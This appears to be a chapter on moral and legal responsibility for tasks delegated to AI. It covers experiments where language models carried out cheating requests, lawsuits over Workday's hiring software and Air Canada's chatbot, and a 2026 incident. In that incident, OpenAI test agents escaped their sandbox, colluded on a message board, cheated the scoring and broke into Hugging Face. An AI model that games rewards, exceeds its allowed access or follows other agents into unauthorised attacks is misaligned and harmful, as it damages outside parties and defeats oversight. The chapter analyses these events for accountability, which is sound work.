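In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a language model. They also reported the rolls themselves. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to what the writers said they wanted, which was similar to the share with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the model than from the human.

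Ordinary language can be as vague as a dial setting, so the moral-cost explanation might have predicted more cheating here. Perhaps people notice what they are asking for when they have to put it in their own words. Participants also completed all three tasks, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

The similar requests to humans and models are also a little surprising. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) cites research in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Its title reports the opposite tendency in another setting, so delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse.

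The larger difference was in what the agents did. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, without revealing whether each instruction was originally for a human or a machine. The people earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The researchers again attribute the difference to feelings of dishonesty, which a human agent has to bear for somebody else's benefit and a model does not.

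Study 4 used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from the model. On average they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent, but independent readers of the instructions saw no difference.

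The working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues breaks down what happened when the writer wanted to declare nothing:

| Income the agent declared | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35% | 35% |
| Part of it | 39% | 4% |
| None | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4 was much more likely than the people to carry out the request in full, but the people were no more likely to be completely honest. Many of them compromised by hiding only some of the income. These results only partly support the idea that human subordinates will refuse dishonest orders, although those who compromise still limit the damage.

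### Telling the model not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop four models from complying with requests for maximum cheating. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these requests in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. The researchers added a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting them. They placed each message in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company can give a model, or at the end of the user's request.

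The ban at the end of the request worked best, and was the only one of the six combinations that stopped GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from mostly complying. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded well to all six. The same kind of ban also worked best in the tax study, where a reminder in the system prompt that misreporting income is dishonest had no clear effect.

A person who wants to cheat won't forbid it in their own request, but a company can add a ban automatically, as the researchers did. The researchers consider this hard to do at scale because every task needs its own ban. That is a serious problem for a general chatbot, but less of an excuse for a company that sells tax software, because it knows what its customers will ask the model to do.

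All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these compliance rates may be quite different for 2026 models. The rates have not necessarily fallen, since the three newer models in the experiment responded less to warnings than GPT-4 did.

### Who gets punished for a delegated decision?

Delegation makes it easier to ask for something dishonest, and it can also protect the principal from blame. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured this protection when people delegated to another person. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth about US$2.40. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each. A could instead leave the choice to B, who could not refuse. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. In another version,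 A could delegate to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to the die, which chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B therefore reduced A's punishment by more than two thirds, while delegating to the die reduced it by only about a third from the 4.64 points A lost in that version for choosing the unfair split directly. People seem to have delegated to avoid punishment, since 17% of As delegated to B when they could not be punished and 56% did when they could. Delegation was also A's most profitable choice on average. When groups played ten rounds, the receivers did not learn to punish delegation more, and As delegated more often in the later rounds.

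The receivers also judged A's decision to delegate differently depending on what B chose. When B chose the fair split, A lost only 0.24 points, even though A had taken the same risk with the receivers' money.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that explained the punishments better than unequal payoffs or bad intentions did. A player's responsibility is their share of the total increase in the probability of the unfair split. Suppose that a fraction α of As choose the unfair split themselves, a fraction δ delegate, and a fraction β of Bs then choose unfairly. Before anyone acts, the probability of the unfair split is α + δβ. Delegation changes it to β, and an unfair choice by B raises it to 1. A's share is therefore

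(β − α − δβ) / (1 − α − δβ),

or zero if delegation made the unfair split less likely. In the experiment α was about 0.17, δ about 0.56 and β about 0.40, which makes A's share less than 2%. Yet of the points that receivers took from A and B in this situation, about a quarter came from A. The receivers evidently held A more responsible than these numbers imply, perhaps because A could have guaranteed the fair split.

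As a moral standard, the measure has an odd consequence. If enough other people in A's position would have chosen the unfair split directly, delegating makes that split less likely, so A bears no responsibility for letting someone who may well be unfair decide for the receivers. But the measure treats chance sensibly. A die cannot be responsible, so if A makes the unfair split more likely by rolling one and that split results, A bears all the responsibility. The program behind the dial in the die-roll experiments cannot be responsible either. A person who set it to "maximize profit" made ten sixes certain, and there was no other person to share the responsibility.

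### Do people blame the machine?

An experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) compared how people judge delegation to humans and to machines. Participants judged the two alike when the result was good, but the paper's results as a whole suggest that decision-makers can get rid of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people thought of AI agents as elaborate dice, since delegating to one would then offer less protection than delegating to a person.

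One possible reason is that people are willing to blame the machine itself. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 American participants a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracted company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions a dry season made many people ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

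Stuart and Kneer found that the type of agent made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the action was, and no general difference to blame. They had expected people to judge the human most harshly and the robot least harshly. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered much more than the type of agent. Participants thought the action was more wrong if Jarvis knew, and this effect was similar for the human, the company and the robot.

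Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that this doesn't show that a robot deserves blame. The story also told participants that the robot could make its own decisions, which assumes much of what philosophers dispute. The questions were only about Jarvis, so the experiment can't show whether blaming the robot reduced blame for the company that put it in charge of the fields. In the experiments on car crashes, where people judged a human and a machine together, they blamed the machine less when both made mistakes. Whether a principal can avoid blame by delegating to an AI agent may therefore depend on whether anyone asks about the principal.

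### When a goal is vague on purpose

Underspecification usually weakens the knowledge condition, but the die-roll experiments are an exception. There was no honest way to earn more than 35 cents, so anyone who turned the dial towards profit could work out that the machine would have to misreport. Köbis and colleagues also asked a separate group how machines would behave after training on each of the three datasets, and the most common expectations were accurate. Many participants could therefore foresee cheating they had not specified.

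A merchant with pricing software is in a different position, because there are many honest ways to increase profit. We can learn little from the vagueness of a goal alone, so it helps to ask whether honest methods could plausibly have achieved it. If a manager gives an AI sales agent a target that no honest salesperson has ever come close to meeting, the manager is more like someone setting the dial than like the merchant.

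Principals can also get a dishonest result without giving instructions, by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose among agents after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Someone who has seen such a record has reason to expect that the agent's next report will be dishonest too.

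A harder case is the principal who suspects that a system will cheat and avoids finding out. Philosophers and lawyers call this wilful ignorance. The argument that it does not excuse the principal goes as follows:

1. Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it.
2. The principal suspected that the system would probably act dishonestly to reach the goal.
3. The principal could easily have checked, for example by reading a few of its reports, or could have forbidden dishonesty.
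4. The principal did neither, in order to be able to deny knowing.
5. So the principal is to blame for their ignorance, and it does not excuse them.

The argument shows that the principal has no excuse, but not that they are as blameworthy as someone who knew. A principal who would have stopped the system on learning the truth seems less blameworthy than one who would have let it continue. The argument also depends heavily on how easy checking was. Nobody can examine everything an agent does, and a user who skips the hundredth report after reading 99 honest ones is not deliberately avoiding the truth.

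If a principal suspects an outcome with good reason, that is usually enough foresight for the outcome to be morally attributed to them. Wilful ignorance matters more for how much blame they deserve, and for legal offences that require actual knowledge.

It is hard to prove this in a single case. Suppose 100 people use the dial and 85 cheat. About five would probably have cheated when reporting for themselves, so around 80 cheated because of the dial. But we can't tell from the experiment which 80, or what each of them was thinking. Some may have known they were cheating and wanted only to avoid saying so. Others may have avoided thinking about it, or assumed that a middle setting was a reasonable compromise.

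Written instructions don't settle what the writer intended either. In Study 3, the writers themselves classified 25% of their instructions as requests for some cheating, but independent readers classified 40% that way. Either the readers saw dishonesty that wasn't there, or some writers understated what they had wanted. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people, presumably because systems can store every instruction. However, an instruction to maximise profit looks the same whether or not its writer wanted cheating. Better evidence would be an earlier draft that was more explicit, a decision to switch off a report on the agent's methods, or a warning that the principal read and ignored.

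These statistics are much stronger evidence against the interface's designer than against any one user. A developer who has seen them can foresee that a profit dial will lead many users to cheat, without knowing which ones. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret its instructions. They also suggest always letting people do the task themselves, which 74% of participants in Studies 3 and 4 said they would prefer in future. A developer who keeps the dial could at least show users what each setting will do before they confirm it. Users could then no longer claim they didn't know, though some would probably still choose to cheat, as about a quarter did when they had to write the rules.

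## Hiring software and a company chatbot in court

In the die-roll experiments, a vague instruction did not show what a particular user had intended. Courts can sometimes avoid that problem, because some legal claims do not depend on anyone's intentions. In California, job applicants are suing the developer of screening software that many employers use. In British Columbia, a customer claimed money from an airline after a chatbot it had deployed gave out wrong information. Both companies argued that someone or something else was responsible.

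### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and that he was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin sets out his allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

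Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. He alleges that the software learned from biased data and reflects employers' biases. The software could also infer his age and race from a résumé that lists a graduation date of 1995 and Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Some employers required personality tests, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on them.

Hiring software can discriminate even when its programmers are not prejudiced. Anthony May, a lawyer quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, gives the example of a company whose executives all went to Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse. Software that looks for people like them may learn to favour both traits. The goal of finding people who resemble successful employees does not account for the possibility that earlier managers chose those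 employees unfairly.

Workday denies the claims. It told the newspaper that its tools consider only job qualifications, that it tests the tools rigorously and that its customers keep full control of hiring.

### The vendor as the employers' agent

The federal discrimination laws in this case apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday asked Lin to dismiss the claims because it was neither and merely sold software. In July 2024 she agreed that it was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the laws define "employer" to include any agent of an employer, and she let the case continue on that basis. Her argument runs as follows:

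1. If an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to an outside agent, the agent can be liable as an employer.
2. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer.
3. Mobley plausibly alleges that employers delegated these functions to Workday by using its software.
4. So applicants can sue Workday as the employers' agent.

"Agent" has its legal meaning here, a person or company that acts on behalf of a principal. Workday is the agent, and it acts through its software. The argument does not release the employers, who cannot escape liability by handing hiring to someone else.

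Workday disputed the first premise, citing an appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Lin answered that the reasons for protecting supervisors do not apply to a software company. Supervisors have limited resources and work under the close control of an employer, who is liable for what they do and so has good reason to prevent misconduct. Nobody had alleged that Workday's customers had such control over its tools. The employers' lack of control is a reason to make another company liable as well, whereas in the cases of the officer and the doctor it was a possible excuse.

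She also described a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool which rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. Without agency liability, it appears nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor had planned it. The vendor would plainly be to blame morally, so the gap is only in legal liability.

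Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés. In an earlier case, a court had held an outside administrator liable, as the employer's agent, for calculating retirement benefits from tables that systematically favoured men. If software were an exception, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

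This doesn't turn every software company into an agent. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its product plays no role in the hiring decision.

Screening software can fall between these examples. If recruiters read every application and treat the software's score as one factor, Workday looks more like the spreadsheet company. If they open only the applications at the top of a ranked list, the software has in effect rejected the rest, even though a recruiter formally decides. Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", which is hard to reconcile with its position that customers make all the decisions. But this wording does not establish how any particular employer used the product.

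### Why a claim about effects needs no intent

Mobley originally made two kinds of claim, one of which was disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed that claim because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Showing that the company knew about discriminatory effects would not have been enough. She left him free to bring the claim again if evidence of intent emerged.

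The other claim was disparate impact, which concerns results. To make an initial case, an applicant has to:

- show that members of a protected group do significantly worse
- identify the specific practice at issue
- show that this practice caused the difference

Suppose a program passes 300 of every 1,000 younger applicants to a recruiter but only 150 of every 1,000 equally qualified applicants over forty. Lawyers can measure that difference and test whether the program caused it. They don't need to find a prejudiced engineer or establish what the software "meant" by a low score, a question that may have no answer.

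This legal division differs from the conditions for moral blame that Porter and colleagues set out. A developer may deserve blame without having intended to discriminate if it could foresee that a tool would unfairly exclude older people and sold it unchanged. And a disparate impact claim can succeed against a company that did not know its software was treating a group badly.

Lin accepted that 100 rejections, some of them in the middle of the night, made it plausible that software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. This would be weak evidence, because all the applications came from one person, so a single unrelated feature of his résumé might explain most of the results, and a quick rejection could come from a simple rule that the employer had set. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the allegations are true. Bussing, in *What the Court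 Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes such a motion as a legal "So what?", because the defendant argues that there is no valid claim even if everything in the complaint is true. The 2024 ruling therefore established that applicants could sue a vendor on this theory, but not that Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

A lawyer on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, says President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against the use of disparate impact theory, at least in cases brought by the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Private applicants such as Mobley can still rely on the theory.

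### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a group case that other applicants could join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that she found this suitable at an early stage although the applicants had sought different jobs at companies that might use the software differently. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. KEYT reported that Workday pointed out that the order relied on "allegations, not evidence". By October 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

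Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees but not applicants. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026 (HR Dive). In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately on whether the law allows the disparate impact claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

In between, in June, she made a ruling under California law that matters more to the question of who is responsible. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she disagreed, because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring. By contrast, a hospital's vicarious liability depends on an employee's negligence.

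The applicants still have to prove that the software had the effects they allege. In May 2026 another judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, which was potentially important evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because the company's lawyers had curated it. The rule may encourage companies to test their products candidly, but it also means that Workday may know much more about its software's effects than the applicants do.

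In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that they argued individual lawsuits would be unrealistically complex and expensive. They also said that Workday used the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court could decide once whether that logic discriminates.

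Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age group. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job advertisement, another scores how well an application fits, and the third searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday says two companies built them, using different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It concludes that a court would have to decide job by job whether it had acted as an employer's agent.

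This objection is serious under Lin's 2024 argument, because Workday is an agent only where an employer delegated a hiring function to it. One employer might have used a score to reject people automatically while another ignored it. But if recruiters at most companies rarely looked beyond the highest scores, the differences between companies would matter much less. Records of which applications recruiters opened would be better evidence of how they used the scores than either side's general description of the software.

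Workday also says there is no evidence that its features assessed most of the 15,000 people. In their written statements, applicants report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features, and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a rejection weaker evidence that the software caused it, but it does little to show that the software is fair. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere, so their accounts would look similar even if the features made rejection somewhat more likely. A proper test would compare success rates among all applicants, but Workday says the data from the case does not include their ages.

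The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027. If Lin breaks up the age group, its members could still bring individual cases, as Infobae explains, but few probably would. In Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, experts say there have been few lawsuits over such tools, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use them.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

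Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

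The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided that the airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation. This required five findings:

1. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.
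4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. People often attribute the quoted phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's interpretation. He answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

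The airline's better argument was that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another, or to check one against the other. That seems right when a chatbot gives a clear answer to a simple question. His reasoning would be less convincing if the chatbot had warned that its answer might be wrong or had promised something absurd, such as free flights for life.

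He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The damages seem to be C$20 too low, because his own figures for the fares and taxes give a difference of C$670.88.

Lawyers cite this decision more widely than its legal weight justifies. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision. The tribunal works informally and can consider evidence that a court would not admit. Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline did not supply the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company might have said more about the care it took or what a customer could reasonably believe. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools that companies had programmed in advance.

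Rivers and Lin also treat the software's role differently. It made no difference to Rivers whether a chatbot or a fixed page gave the information, because Air Canada was communicating with its own customer, so the chatbot's autonomy did not excuse the airline. Lin needed to know how much the software did because she was deciding whether a company other than the employer could be liable, and the software's autonomy helped bring its developer into the case.

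### Wrong answers that nobody wrote

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so an employee may have written the wrong answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot is a clearer case of underspecification. It advised people on running a business and told owners they could legally take a share of workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* notes that nobody at City Hall had written code to produce these answers, which an AI model had generated.

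No court has ruled on the city's responsibility for the chatbot's answers. If one followed Rivers's reasoning, it would not matter that no person wrote them, because they were still the city's information to the public. Deciding what reasonable care required would be harder, since nobody could check in advance every answer a model might generate. But users soon found the mistakes, so testers who asked about tips, food hygiene and dismissals before the launch would probably have found some too. The city also chose to let a model answer legal questions freely, when it could have had the chatbot quote approved text.

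A restaurant owner who followed the advice and kept workers' tips would still owe them the money. Ignorance of the law would be a poor defence, as it was for the driver who ran a red light. The owner might then try to recover the loss from the city, arguing that few sources seem more trustworthy on local rules. But a Canadian tribunal's decision would not bind a court in New York, and public bodies often have legal protections that an airline lacks.

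### Attribution without personhood

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, explain in a white paper why neither case depends on making software a legal person. Mondaq summarises their distinction between three issues: status (whether something is a legal person with rights and duties), attribution (whom the law treats as having acted) and governance (practical arrangements such as liability rules, regulation and insurance). They argue that attribution "can operate without status".

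Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, confused whether a chatbot has legal status with who is responsible for what it says. A chatbot has no legal status, so it cannot be responsible for its own statements, but the law can attribute them to the airline. Giving the chatbot legal status would not necessarily have helped Air Canada, since employers regularly have to answer for their employees, who are legal persons.

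Gervais and Nay apply the same idea to intention. Courts never observe intentions directly. They infer them from conduct, and they attribute the intentions of employees to companies, which have no minds. The paper therefore proposes five factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system went beyond what a person had directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
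- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- where it operates, including whether the setting is risky or the users are vulnerable

This proposal is not an established legal test. It would also be difficult to apply to Mobley's failed claim of intentional discrimination, because Lin asked whether Workday intended its tools to discriminate, not whether the tools behaved as if they intended to. Nor do the factors settle who should be held responsible, which according to Mondaq could be developers, deployers, users or the firms that combine different systems. California has since barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but this does not determine which of those parties is liable.

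Attribution needs an identifiable person or company. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, whose work Harvard Magazine describes, compare AI systems to animals under medieval English law. In their comparison, MyCity resembles a Pomeranian, a fairly harmless dog whose owner pays for any damage, and dangerous systems without an owner are more like wolves. For those that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests legal liability like a corporation's, backed by insurance pools or compensation funds. Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument". Their argument is stronger than Weinstock's for hiring software and company chatbots, because these have obvious owners. If nobody can find an owner, an insurance fund like the one suggested for weapons could pay the victim without making the software a legal person.

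### The companies missing from each case

Neither decision divides responsibility between companies, because each claimant pursued only one. The employers that rejected Mobley are not defendants, although they chose the software and may have decided how much to rely on it. Rivers did not discuss whether another firm had supplied the chatbot. The jury in the Tesla case had to assign percentages of responsibility to a driver and a manufacturer, but Lin has so far decided only that Workday can be sued.

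If Workday lost and its contracts allowed it to recover money from customers, someone would have to work out which features each employer had switched on, how its recruiters used the scores and which rejections resulted. This is much the same job-by-job inquiry that Workday now says makes a class action unworkable.

Moral blame requires other evidence. For Workday, it would help to know what the bias tests found and what managers did about the results. If the tests were thorough and found no problem, a hidden bias might make the company liable without making anyone there blameworthy. Managers would have little excuse if they saw a clear disparity and kept selling the product. The case may end without the applicants finding out, because the test data is privileged. At Air Canada, the relevant people are those who approved the chatbot's answers or decided not to check them. Rivers did not need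 to identify them to award Moffatt a refund.

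## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. The break-in harmed a company that had nothing to do with the agents' task, whereas Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed one of the airline's own customers. OpenAI had built the agents, given them the task and launched them, so it is easy to name a responsible company, but harder to say which of its decisions it should answer for and under which law.

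### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a given program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

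OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test that had fewer protections than the products OpenAI offers customers. Staff had switched off the filters that stop models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. The company's monitoring software, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, was not running on the test either.

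Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, about 22% of the total. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and some were allowed to run for days.

The agents left the environment meant to contain them and reached the internet. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look legitimate.

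The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. They expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flags, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into an account at another, unnamed service. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

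### Had anyone told the agents not to?

METR reports that the agents were told to get a flag in each task using only one specified vulnerability, and were warned that any other approach would fail. They still found a way nobody wanted, but their goal was better specified than that of the support agent, whose manager measured it by ticket speed and gave no such warning.

The warning mainly covered what would earn credit, though, and the agents responded by trying to disguise their cheating. METR's summary of the instructions does not mention a rule against attacking other companies. Perhaps nobody thought one was necessary, because the agents weren't supposed to be able to reach other companies.

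Some agents inferred the broader limit anyway. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued with it. Another noted that its task was to exploit the test program, not Hugging Face, and paused. It went ahead after a different agent posted a "GO" message without the authority to do so. A few refused to take part. METR used AI to read most of the transcripts and warns that this may have introduced errors, but these remarks are direct quotations from the agents.

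If the goal was underspecified, the people who wrote it should be questioned first, because they could have said more. If the agents broke a stated limit, better wording might not have helped, and the people to question are those who trained the agents and those who relied on instructions and a sealed environment to control them. The email agent that ignored Summer Yue's request to confirm before acting also broke a stated limit, on a smaller scale.

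Both descriptions are partly right here, but the second explains more. The agents broke the stated rule about method, while the rule about outsiders was at most implied. An agent does not seem to lack instructions if it writes that its conduct is probably unauthorised and then continues.

### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed tracing responsibility through five layers of human choice. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarises his paper. At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. OpenAI has not named individuals, so the table lists roles.

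| Layer | Decision in the Hugging Face case | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Count a retrieved flag as success, on tasks that might be impossible | The test's authors and the OpenAI staff who adopted it |
| Training | Use feedback that reinforced some cheating | OpenAI staff who trained the research model |
| Deployment | Run the agents without the usual filters and monitors | OpenAI staff who set up the test |
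| User instruction | Start the agents on the tasks | OpenAI researchers |
| Later care | Continue testing after early warnings | OpenAI's security and research teams |

Under the framework, someone is responsible at every layer, but nearly always someone at the same company. The framework is mainly useful here for separating the decisions OpenAI could defend from those it could not.

Very hard tasks were worth including because a test that current models can pass completely cannot show when a new model is better. The impossible tasks were included by accident, since it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. But 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI could have given agents credit for reporting that a task seemed impossible, and it now says it is training them to report this.

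OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. It says only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. Nobody had decided to reward break-ins, but the general kind of failure was foreseeable because developers have known for at least a decade that systems trained on rewards find unintended ways to get them.

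*Deployment.* The filters had to be off to measure what the models could do. But the test could have been monitored, because software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not lower the agent's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but it still makes the lack of monitoring the hardest of these decisions to defend.

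The user instruction layer fits this case least well. The only human instruction was an ordinary request from the researchers who started the test, who asked the agents to solve test tasks. The requests that drew many agents into the attack came from other agents. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board during the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. The people who trained the agents may be more relevant, because OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together.

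Hilbert also lists four obstacles to enforcing responsibility: long supply chains, lack of access to evidence, systems that change after release, and slow lawsuits. Lack of access to evidence matters most here. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had handled the incident. Most of what is known about training, deployment and later care therefore comes from OpenAI.

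OpenAI has published findings that embarrass it, which makes its account more credible. A court would still want evidence not selected by the company. Hilbert proposes a presumption that, if foreseeable harm occurs, would require a company to show it had taken adequate care. This would help outsiders who know something went wrong but can't see the company's records.

### The warnings in May and June

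OpenAI had several warnings, which matter for the fifth layer, later care. This timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter public account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call staff trace a security alert to agents taking ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
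| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

Stopping the June run would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face only if it had also led someone to investigate what the agents were doing and delay the later runs. The test runs that carried out the attack did not start until 7 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service that the agents had taken over.

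The decision to restart on 7 July is more directly connected to the attack. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about. One team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had linked it to the alert in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or did not understand its importance. This is the problem of many hands inside one company, because the relevant knowledge was spread across people who did not combine it.

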